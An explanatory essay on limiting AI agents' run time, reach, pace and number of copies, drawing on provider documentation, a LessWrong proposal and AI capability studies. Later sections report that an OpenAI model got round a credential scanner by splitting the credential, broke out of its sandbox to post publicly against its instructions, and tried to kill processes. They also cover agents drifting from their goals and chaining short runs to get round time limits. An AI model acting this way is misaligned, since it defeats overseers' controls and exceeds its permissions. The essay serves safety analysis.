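# Limiting how long, where, how fast and in how many copies AI agents may run

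## What would be limited, and how is each quantity measured?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents now write and test programs, sort incoming fault reports and post messages to colleagues, sometimes for hours or days at a stretch. Some writers on AI safety propose making agents safer by capping four quantities: how long an agent runs, where it can act, how fast it acts, and how many copies of it exist and how quickly they multiply. These caps appeal partly because an engineer can set them without understanding why the model behaves as it does. But each quantity can be measured in several units, and the choice of unit determines what the cap restrains.

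### An agent that repairs software overnight

Suppose an AI agent starts work at two every morning, takes the top bug from a programming team's list, tries to fix it, and leaves a proposed change for a person to review. This example comes from *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a service that runs such jobs on its own computers.

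The model is the trained system that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. In the nightly job, the harness sends the model its assignment, and the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that opens the file containing the fault. The harness opens the file and returns the contents. The model then outputs requests for an edit and a test. Anthropic describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the harness from the sandbox, an enclosed computing environment in which the agent can run code and edit files. Because the model's requests pass through the harness, it is a natural place to count, delay or refuse them.

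A run is the period from an agent's start to its stop on one assignment, so each night's repair is one run. A copy is one running instance of an agent. If a team has its agent review every proposed code change through Anthropic's service, two updates to the same change start two independent sessions, so two copies may run at the same time. Both can use the same stored model, so an operator can add copies by starting more harnesses, without training or building another model.

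No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". The repair agent has little supervision, since everyone is asleep, but its adaptability and the complexity of its goals and environment are modest.

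### The four quantities

**Time.** The simplest measure is clock time. In *Agent Contracts*, a formal scheme for limiting what agents consume, Ye and Tan (2026) write the limit as t − t₀ ≤ τ, where t₀ is when the agent starts, t is the current time and τ is the permitted duration. Clock time includes idle periods, so an agent that waits four hours for a reviewer has used four hours. Running time excludes them. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a running-time meter that counts overlapping work once, so three threads running in parallel for an hour add one hour to the total. Adding up each thread's computing time would give three hours.

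A limit can also be set in tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that models read and write. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that may use 100,000 tokens on a security check of some code. The first round uses 5,000 tokens. The second uses 6,800, of which 2,800 are the output of a tool, and the third, which includes the final report, uses 7,200, leaving 81,000. (The software resends the whole conversation to the model in every round, but the count includes each piece of text only once.) A token limit caps how much text the agent processes, and it can be converted into a time limit only if the agent's speed is known. An agent that processes 50 tokens a second would use up 100,000 in about 33 minutes; at 200 a second it would take a little over eight.

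Some services combine several quantities into one dollar amount. Anthropic's session budget prices tokens at each model's list rate, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour. A $20 budget would cover 250 hours of running time if the agent used nothing else. A dollar cap therefore stops an agent that produces a lot of text fairly soon, but barely limits a slow one. A limit can also count steps, and some proposals use a step count to decide when an agent must stop for a person's approval.

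**Operating space.** For a delivery robot or a drone, operating space is an area of ground or a volume of air, which can be measured in square or cubic metres. The repair agent has no body, so its operating space consists of the files it can open, the networks it can reach and the accounts it can use. According to Anthropic, a scheduled job's reach depends on the stores of code that the customer selects, the network access of the environment, and the connectors, which are links to outside services such as a team's chat. By default, the network setting allows requests only to an approved list of sites. Connectors go through Anthropic's own servers, however, so the list does not restrict them, and a new job starts with all of the customer's connectors unless the customer removes some. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes similar limits on another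 coding agent, which has a sandbox, a firewall between it and the internet, and restrictions on which branches (parallel versions of the code) it can change.

In practice, people define an agent's digital operating space with a list, because no single number captures it. One could count sites, accounts or permissions, but an agent that can read forty code repositories may be able to do less damage than an agent with one account that makes payments.

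In some safety writing, "volume" means the space in which an agent acts, as in the volume of a room. Engineers more often use it to mean an amount of work, as when an older version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* cautions customers about bursts of "requests at a high volume". An agent that sends a million messages from a single account does a high volume of work in a very small space. From here on, "volume" has only the spatial meaning, and the usual term for it is "operating space".

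**Action rate** is the number of actions with outside effects that an agent takes per unit of time. Sending a message, making a payment and editing shared code all count, but reasoning and writing a draft that the agent later deletes do not. Commercial meters count requests to the model instead. The current version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets standard limits of between 1,000 and 13,000 requests per minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier, and these cover all the copies that an organisation runs. A limit on requests is a rough stand-in for a limit on actions, because a request may lead to no outside action, if the model only reasons, or to a great many, if the model writes a script that sends a thousand emails.

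The effect of a rate limit also depends on the period over which the rate is averaged. Sixty actions an hour could mean one a minute, or sixty in the first minute and none for the rest of the hour. Anthropic notes that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which prevents bursts within the minute.

**Copies.** A copy cap sets the maximum number of instances that may run at once. The replication rate is how quickly that number grows, often given as a doubling time. Limiting how fast copies start does not by itself cap how many run at once. Anthropic, for example, accepts at most 300 requests a minute from one organisation to create agents, sessions and similar resources on its hosted service. If all 300 started sessions that lasted ten minutes each, 3,000 would be running at any moment; if each lasted an hour, 18,000 would be. The number running is the starting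 rate multiplied by the length of a run, so adding a time limit to this rate limit would also limit the number of copies.

### Caps, refills and expiry

A fixed cap is an amount that an agent uses up. Docker's *Budget*, part of the documentation for a tool that runs agents, gives an example that limits one run to $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The run stops when it crosses any of these limits.

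Agents tend to exceed fixed caps by a little. Ye and Tan point out that the controlling software can count the tokens a request consumed only after the model replies, so a cap can block the next request but cannot stop the current one. GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, gives the same reason for describing its coding assistant's limit as a soft cap in *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026). Anthropic gives the example of a session with a budget of 50 cents that pauses at 53. The excess can be larger. In one of fifty trials of a research task, Ye and Tan's software halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had consumed 56,000.

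Caps also differ in what they cover. Ye and Tan require that the total consumption of all agents in a system stay within one budget: Σ cⱼ ≤ B, where cⱼ is what agent j consumes and B is the budget. This stops an agent from escaping its limit by handing work to helpers, but it doesn't limit the total across separate runs. When an Anthropic customer sets a budget on a deployment (a standing arrangement that starts sessions), each new session gets the full amount, so a $20 budget on an agent that runs once a night permits $7,300 a year. Limiting the number of runs helps limit the total. Anthropic's service for scheduled jobs began with a maximum of 5 to 25 runs a day, depending on the customer's plan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code routines let AI fix bugs and review code on autopilot*.

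A rate limit, by contrast, refills, so it limits an agent's pace but never ends its run. Anthropic uses a method known as a token bucket, in which the "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text. For example, a bucket might hold 60 permits and gain one a minute until it is full. Each action uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. An agent that starts with a full bucket can take at most 60 + 60t actions in t hours, which is 660 in ten hours and more than half a million in a year.

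An expiring permission ends an agent's run unless somebody renews it. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the company operating an agent could make it "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises it. The repair agent depends on a simpler permission, the customer's connection to GitHub. If that connection lapses, Anthropic's service skips the nightly runs, and after 72 hours it switches the job off until a person switches it back on. Expiry does not limit how much an agent does before the deadline, and a person who renews out of habit can extend the permission indefinitely. But it does stop an agent that nobody is watching. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a team of four were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. An authorisation that expired every evening would have stopped them on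 the first day, unless somebody had renewed it without reviewing it.

### External limits and goal-level limits

An external limit comes from something outside the model, such as the harness, a cloud provider or a chip. A goal-level limit is part of the goal that the agent's makers have trained or designed it to pursue. For the repair agent, an external time limit might be a harness that stops calling the model at six in the morning, whatever the model last produced. Under a goal-level limit, nothing that happened after six would count towards the agent's success, so it would have no reason to continue.

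Many current limits fall between the two. Under Anthropic's task budget, the model receives a running countdown of the tokens it has left and paces its work to finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget advisory because the model may exceed it to finish a step when stopping midway would do more harm than continuing. The countdown comes from outside the model, but it works only because the model is trained to follow it. A separate setting caps the number of tokens in one reply and cuts the reply off at that limit without needing the model's cooperation.

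Ye and Tan call these soft and hard enforcement. They cite earlier findings that language models often exceed a stated token budget when it is tight, so they add a monitor outside the model that totals consumption after each action and halts the agent once it breaches a limit. Hard enforcement is more dependable, but it stops some jobs before they are finished.

### Why one cap does not fix the total

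Time, action rate and the number of copies multiply. If N copies each take r actions an hour for T hours, the total number of actions is

A = N × r × T.

A thousand copies of an agent, each taking 60 actions an hour, take 600,000 actions in 10 hours. If a regulator halves the permitted time to five hours and the operator responds by running 2,000 copies, the total is still 600,000. At the same pace, a single copy would need 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months, to take that many actions, while 10,000 copies would need one hour.

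The formula assumes that every copy works at a steady pace throughout. Otherwise, the total is the sum of each copy's rate multiplied by its hours. The formula leaves out operating space because that determines which actions are possible, not how many the agents take. The total measures activity rather than harm, since a corrected spelling mistake and a deleted database each count as one action. Even so, the formula shows that capping only one of hours, pace and copies does not cap the total.

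## What does the proposal to limit all four quantities say?

The most explicit proposal to cap all four quantities comes from ank, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI safety. ank listed the four limits in a 2025 essay on the nature of intelligence. *Share AI Safety Ideas* (ank, 2025), a thread posted on 26 February, invited people to post any safety idea, however half-baked, and ank's own answer put numbers on some of the limits. In *All of ank's Comments + Replies*, ank calls the proposals in that answer "intentionally over the top" and asks readers to look for the strongest version of them, so the numbers are better read as starting points for discussion than as estimates.

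### The four limits

ank would prefer that nobody build agents that run indefinitely. Failing that, a person should start each run, the run should be a very short burst, and something like a self-destruct timer should end it. The limit in the thread is looser: agents shouldn't work more hours a day than people do. The nightly repair agent could keep to an eight-hour day for years, at 2,920 hours a year, while a timer set to "a moment", ank's word, might stop it before it had finished reading the code. The repair agent might also break the rule about who starts a run, since a person sets up its schedule once and the software starts it every night after that.

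ank calls operating space the "volume of operation" and wants it as close to zero as possible. The one specific ban covers uninhabited places: remote islands, Antarctica, everything underground and outer space (in the thread, only half of outer space). ank gives no reason for choosing these, but presumably nobody there would notice an agent or get in its way. People usually do the opposite with dangerous things, and test explosives far from towns. The ban would keep a robot out of a mine and let the same robot into a hospital. ank also leaves open whether an agent operates where its computers are or where its actions take effect, so an agent on a server in Frankfurt that steers a drone over Antarctica might or might not break the rule. For the repair agent, which works on files in ordinary data centres, the ban changes nothing.

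The essay defines speed as the volume of operation divided by the time of operation. ank wants it as low as possible and describes the worst case as an agent that could alter every atom in the universe at once, though ank concedes this is probably impossible. In the thread, ank says that agents should never be faster than humans.

On copies, ank worries that AI systems can multiply quickly, whereas a child takes about 18 years to raise and the human population will, on ank's figures, stay below 10 billion. In the essay, ank suggests that people might one day keep up by cloning themselves inside a simulation, but doesn't propose a cap. In the thread, ank does propose one, saying the number of agents should never exceed half the human population.

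Beyond the four quantities, the thread says that no agent should be smarter than the average person, and that nobody should build agents at all without a mathematical proof of safety and the consent of at least half of humanity. It also calls for a vote at least once a year on how to change AI, partly as practice in switching it off. Finally, ank wants agents that "love being changed", which is a limit on their goals. The timer and the proposed guarantees from chip makers are external limits, and ank doesn't say which kind of limit should prevail if they conflict.

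### Why the safest agent would occupy no space or time

ank treats power as a stock of choices. Picture time as a tree that branches downwards from 2025, in which each branch is a choice somebody could make. An agent, human or artificial, is the sum of the branches it takes. Two agents cannot take the same branch, and if both try, they collide and the branch dies. An agent that takes more therefore leaves less for everyone else. In ank's diagram, an artificial agent starts in the middle with people on either side, and they almost manage to cut it off. It gets one branch too many, spreads, and by 2030 holds all of them, and the people are dead.

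If power consists of choices held across space and time, and a small lead can grow until nobody can reverse it, then the safest agent makes no choices and occupies no space or time. Each of the four limits brings an agent closer to that state.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that choices are exclusive. Some are, since nobody else can spend a budget that an agent has already spent. But when the repair agent fixes a fault overnight, the programmers have more choices the next morning. The argument works best for agents that compete with people for scarce things such as money, land or control of a computer system, and poorly for agents that make things people want.

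Milan W, another LessWrong user, raised a related problem when ank proposed a "doomsday clock" that would compare the total freedoms of AI systems with those of people. Milan W thought ank might be confusing capabilities with freedom. A model that has absorbed a thousand chemistry textbooks has a capability, but it can't use that knowledge unless somebody connects it to tools. ank counts holding the knowledge as a freedom in itself. The difference matters because ank's danger sign is the point where AI agents' total freedoms exceed humanity's. Nobody has a unit for freedoms, so people can only guess how close the world is to that point. ank put it 10–50% of the way there and called the figure a wild guess.

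The idea of a total does, however, explain why someone would want several limits at once. ank says that no agent should have more freedom than the average person. Suppose there are H people with an average freedom of f, at most H/2 agents, and no agent with more than f. The agents' total is then at most

(H/2) × f = Hf/2,

which is half the human total. Drop the limit on copies, and a large enough number of modest agents could exceed the human total. Drop the limit on each agent, and a single one could. ank doesn't do this sum, but it is probably the best case for treating the limits as a package.

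### A place instead of an agent

ank wants the limits mainly because people might build agents anyway. The preferred alternative is what ank calls "place AI". A language model in storage is a file of numbers, which ank describes as a static shape made of words and the vectors (directions and distances) between them. It does nothing until a processor computes with it. ank would leave the shape static and let people explore it, perhaps as a three-dimensional world like a computer game, built on a digital copy of the Earth. In ank's analogy, a chatbot is a librarian who reads out short quotations and keeps visitors out of the library, while an agent is a librarian who goes out and rearranges the visitors' homes. Place AI would open the library. People would be the only agents in it, with simple programs of the kind that run the background characters in older video games.

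Milan W asked how a static place could be useful, imagining a garden where the grass is rigid and the water doesn't flow. ank drew on long-exposure photographs to answer. If a computer stored every moment of the garden as a separate three-dimensional shape and stacked the shapes in order, a visitor could move through them like the frames of a film. The visitor would see the water flow, though nothing in the stack would change. Milan W took this to mean that events are computed in advance, and ank agreed.

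Keeping a model static offers less protection than it seems to. Every language model stored on a disk today is already static in ank's sense, and anyone who has the file, enough computing power and a harness can turn it into an agent. ank accepts that people can make a static model unsafe. Safety therefore depends on having some way to stop people from running the file as an agent.

A user called daijin questioned whether people would want place AI, since the simulated planet seemed like overkill, and asked why a plain text chat wouldn't do. People often choose a chatbot over a library because the sources are dense and it takes effort to get what they need from them. Walking through the library would still leave that effort to the visitor. The objection is stronger for agents, which people use to get work done. The team with the repair agent wants the fault fixed, and a tour of everything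 the model has absorbed about software would not fix it. ank also thinks place AI may take longer to build than agents with general, human-like abilities. If so, the limits would have to work during a period when such agents exist and place AI does not.

### Short runs raise the measured speed

Two of ank's four limits pull against each other. If V is the space an agent reaches and T is the length of its run, ank's speed is

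s = V / T.

For an agent with no body, V can be the number of computer systems it reaches. An agent that reaches 100 systems in ten hours has a speed of 10 systems an hour. If it reaches the same 100 in one hour, its run is shorter, but its speed is ten times higher.

| Systems reached | Length of run | Speed on ank's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours | 10 an hour |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 an hour |
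| 1 | 1 second | 3,600 an hour |
| 100 | 1 year | about 0.01 an hour |

The agent in the third row touches one system for one second. This is about as close to ank's ideal as a working agent can get, yet it has the highest speed in the table. The agent in the last row runs all year without stopping and has the lowest speed. An operator trying to minimise speed could do so by letting the agent run for longer.

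The conflict goes away if both quantities are capped and nobody tries to minimise the ratio. An agent that may reach at most 10 new systems an hour and run for at most two hours can reach at most 20 systems. Shortening the run then reduces the space it can reach, as ank intended. The bound covers only one run of one copy, so the total still depends on the number of copies and runs.

ank's speed also differs from action rate. An agent that spends an hour sending a million messages from one account has a speed of just one account an hour. The definition measures how fast an agent spreads, which is what matters for something like a computer virus, but it misses the agent that does great damage without moving. The thread's rule that agents should be no faster than people would cover that case if "faster" refers to the pace of their actions. ank doesn't say whether it does.

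### What a cap of four billion would restrain

The cap of half the human population is about 4 billion agents, far more than any fleet reported so far. Anthropic's limit on starting sessions could allow one organisation to run 18,000 at once, and it would take about 222,000 organisations running that many to reach the cap.

The cap also doesn't address ank's worry about how fast agents multiply. If a population started with one copy and doubled every day, it would pass 4 billion after 32 days. About a day before it reached the cap, it would still be at only half the permitted number. A limit on the doubling time would apply from the first day, but ank proposes none for AI.

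Full compliance would still allow 4 billion agents as clever as the average person, working human hours at human speed, and together they could do roughly the work of 4 billion people. One company could own all of them, since ank doesn't say how to divide the allowance among companies or countries. It also doesn't say whether a helper that an agent starts for a few seconds counts as another agent.

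### Limits or abolition?

Taken at face value, ank's argument supports a ban on agents. If one branch too many can end in catastrophe, and nobody can tell in advance which branch it will be, any limit above zero carries that risk. ank also holds that tools and places can give people everything agents can, so people would lose nothing by forgoing agents. ank comes close to proposing a ban, writing that people should avoid perpetual agents "or at least" limit them, and would allow an agent only after simulations had shown it to be safe and people had voted for it.

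A case for limits needs different premises: that agents can do something worthwhile that other software can't, and that the danger rises gradually, so that a small allowance carries a small risk. Both are plausible. daijin's point about effort supports the first, and the second is true of many ordinary accidents, since an agent that deletes files by mistake will usually delete fewer in a minute than in a day. But someone would still have to weigh benefit against risk at each setting to decide, for instance, whether the repair agent should get ten minutes or four hours. ank's figures come from comparing agents with people, and the length of a human working day is little help in judging whether an agent is more dangerous in its ninth hour than in its eighth. Earlier writers on AI safety instead proposed limiting the task itself, so that an agent has nothing left to do once it has done enough.

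### How readers responded

Few people engaged with any of this. The first long post by ank, a 40-minute read from 11 February 2025, had 13 points and eight comments in the *Embedded Agency* topic listing on GreaterWrong, a separate site that displays LessWrong's posts. A story ank published a week later had −1 points and no comments on GreaterWrong. Another author's post from the day after that story, on how people might safely hand work over to AI, had 83 points and 58 comments there. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of ank's thread had a score of 4.

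The people who answered in *Share AI Safety Ideas* mostly offered their own ideas. One suggested finding and removing the parts of a model that represent its identity as an assistant, so that it could still answer questions but not act as an agent. Another would make AI-written code pass tests before deployment and then give it only a certain amount of resources, which at least resembles an external limit. Milan W referred ank to existing work on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. About a month later, ank started a second thread with the same title and used an answer there to criticise the forum's voting system.

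ank blamed the poor reception on an unusual writing style, a badly chosen title, and short posts that left out the context. Garrett Baker, another user, found it more likely that the ideas weren't very good, since a 40-minute post ought to contain at least one insight that its author can explain briefly. The votes don't settle the matter, because a reader can dislike the prose or the simulated multiverse without having a view on time limits. In these exchanges nobody noticed the conflict between short runs and low speed, or asked where the figure of half of humanity came from. There is no sign that any research group, company or government has adopted the four limits as a set.

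## Is an agent safer if it runs for less time?

ank takes the limit on an agent's hours from the human working day, but other research suggests better reasons for one. A longer run lets an agent finish harder tasks, including harmful ones. Its errors may build up, and it may wander from its instructions. And each time it has to stop, people get an occasion to look at what it has done. The evidence is strongest for the first of these arguments, and mostly comes from computer hacking.

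### Longer runs reach harder tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a mock company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over by completing 32 steps, starting with scouting the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit. The network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI draws no conclusion about well-defended systems.

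*More compute, more capability* reports that no agent in AISI's later tests completed a takeover with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore have prevented every complete takeover, though an agent could still have got partway in.

AISI saw a similar pattern in smaller hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget still cost only about $10 on average, so price alone won't keep runs short.

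This pattern suggests that a mild limit would do little to reduce what an agent can do. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount of capability, each halving removes the same amount, so cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 25 million reduces capability no more than cutting it from two million to one. A severe cut has a larger effect, but the agent can still do a lot. AISI estimates that with 50 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 14 hours, with an 80% chance of success. With a twentieth of that budget, they could still complete tasks that take an expert about two hours.

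Limits look better when an agent has a known, ordinary job. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 software engineering tasks. Raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million improved the success rate by only 0.3 of a percentage point on average. The gain was larger on 12 hard mathematics problems, where going from one million tokens to 10 million added almost 12 points. The repair agent's work resembles the software tasks, so a cap of 16 million tokens would barely reduce its success rate and would keep it well below the number of tokens any model has needed to take over The Last Ones.

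That margin will shrink as models improve. On four of six sets of tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens than older ones on the problems they could solve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reports that models trained with more computing power score higher at any given budget. A cap that holds back this year's model may be too loose for next year's, so somebody has to keep retesting and lowering it.

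### Human hours and machine hours

Researchers often describe an agent's ability in hours, which is easy to confuse with how long the agent runs. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects the model to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model on it about eight times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

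p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln t − a)),

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is one half, so ln t = a/b. At the 80% horizon, which is shorter, ln t = (a − ln 4)/b.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most estimates stayed within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,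 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit.

Time horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it may need far less time than that. The 30 million tokens for The Last Ones would take more than eight hours at 1,000 tokens a second, but 50 minutes at 10,000 a second. A regulator who capped runs at 12 hours because the model had a 12-hour horizon might therefore not restrain the agent at all. An agent can also run for longer than its horizon. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work unattended for more than 30 hours, at a time when METR put the leading models' horizons at three to six hours.

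A token cap tracks the length of a task better than a clock does. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person needed, although individual tasks varied widely. The time a person needs is an uneven guide to difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

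Critics doubt that the horizons describe real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that software can score METR's tasks automatically, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview with data on the work that AI companies give their models. At Google, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for unclear assignments and faulty tools.

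METR has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. One new task asked models to design AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In work like this, a longer run may only prolong the failure, and a time limit prevents little. Hacking is different because an agent can check at once whether a password works, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most where agents can check their own results.

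### Do agents drift from their instructions?

If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour, the chance that it does so at least once in ten hours is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Splitting the work into ten one-hour runs doesn't change that total, because the agent still works for ten hours. Shorter runs make the same amount of work safer only if the hourly risk rises as a run goes on.

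The risk would rise if agents gradually stopped pursuing the goal in their instructions, a problem researchers call goal drift. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to the fund's real goal of low emissions, before switching to that goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, often by failing to sell the polluting companies they had bought. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on course after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

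Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies. The drift seems to come much more from agents copying the pattern of their past behaviour than from the length of the record. The researchers call the gibberish result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

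Newer models hold out better, at least when they start clean. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave a similar job to models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. A fund wholly in the right stocks scores 0, one wholly in the wrong stocks scores 1, and one split 70–30 scores 0.3. Over 30 steps, every newer model scored close to zero, despite messages pressing it to change course.

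Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models that had resisted pressure on their own continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Longer inherited histories were also harder to recover from. In a version of the goal-switching test, two models consistently recovered from a history with a 16-step first phase, but only GPT-5.1 did when that phase lasted 32 steps. The effect depended heavily on the setting, though, and changed when the researchers moved from stock trading to a simulated emergency room.

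Thirty steps is a short run for an agent that works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that a model it had trained to remember them stayed on course for longer, but it published no figures. The risk per hour therefore probably rises for some models, though training can slow the rise. A bad history can also make an agent start drifting in its first minute.

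### A stop as a chance to look

OpenAI also describes behaviour that a review might catch. During limited internal use, the long-running model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to recover them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the complete credential never passed through the scanner. A system that checks each action separately could approve every step. A person who read the whole sequence could easily have spotted the evasion, because the model wrote in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

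A time limit gives people a chance to do that kind of reading, but they may restart the agent out of habit without doing it, just as they may renew an expiring permission. An hour's work may also run to millions of tokens, more than a reviewer could read in a day. A limit counted in steps would at least make a fast agent stop for review sooner than a slow one.

OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This uses people's attention better than an hourly stop, which may interrupt harmless work and miss brief misbehaviour between stops. But an hourly stop, unlike the monitor, doesn't depend on detecting a problem.

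When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. Only a timeout kept it from doing damage. An operator could reasonably use both a monitor and a timer, with the timer as a backstop for whatever the monitor misses.

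### Quick harm and lasting effects

The most obvious objection to time limits is that a fast agent can do harm in minutes. The repair agent could delete a database in seconds. In another incident that OpenAI describes, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. A 50-minute limit might have stopped this model, but a two-hour limit would not have.

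People who favour time limits can accept this objection and keep most of their position. A time limit guards against harm that takes a long time to prepare, such as taking over a network, and limits on where and how fast the agent acts have to guard against quicker harm. The objection does show that a time limit that allows useful work won't be sufficient by itself.

The contest also shows how an agent's effects can outlast its run. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the contest. An agent can also extend its effects without anyone's help, by scheduling a program to start after its run has ended. If a time limit doesn't cover the programs an agent leaves behind, the agent can easily get around it, even by accident.

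Operators can partly solve this problem by barring the agent from scheduling anything, or by deleting, after its run ends, every job and account it created. They can also hold back its results until somebody has checked them, as the repair agent's team already does. None of these measures can undo a message that somebody has already read, so somebody has to check each message before it goes out.

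### Ten one-hour runs

Another objection is that an operator can chain short runs into a long one. Suppose a company caps runs at one hour, its agent processes three million tokens an hour, and the job is an attack like The Last Ones, which no model has completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten consecutive runs, each continuing the work of the previous one, would reach that total.

If runs can share notes, the agent ends each one-hour run by writing down what it has found, which passwords work and what to try next. The next run reads the notes and carries on. The time limit does little more than briefly interrupt the work nine times over ten runs, by which point the agent has used 30 million tokens on the same task and has some chance of finishing it.

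Long runs already work much like this. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness replaced earlier parts of the conversation with the model's own summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A run of several million tokens was therefore a series of shorter stretches connected by summaries.

Without notes, each run starts over, uses its three million tokens and stops far short of the end. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies within a narrow range, so ten attempts that are all much too short are unlikely to include a lucky shortcut. Repeated attempts help more with easier attacks. If an attack fits within an hour and succeeds 5% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one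 success, with or without notes.

Notes also affect the risk of drift. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance an agent seriously departs from its instructions is 1% in the first hour and rises by one percentage point an hour, to 10% in the tenth.

| Arrangement | Tokens spent on one line of work | Chance of a departure if the risk stays at 1% an hour | Chance if the risk climbs from 1% to 10% |
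|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-hour run | 30 million | 10% | 43% |
| Ten runs with shared notes | 30 million | 10% | up to 43% |
| Ten runs without notes | 3 million | 10% | 10% |

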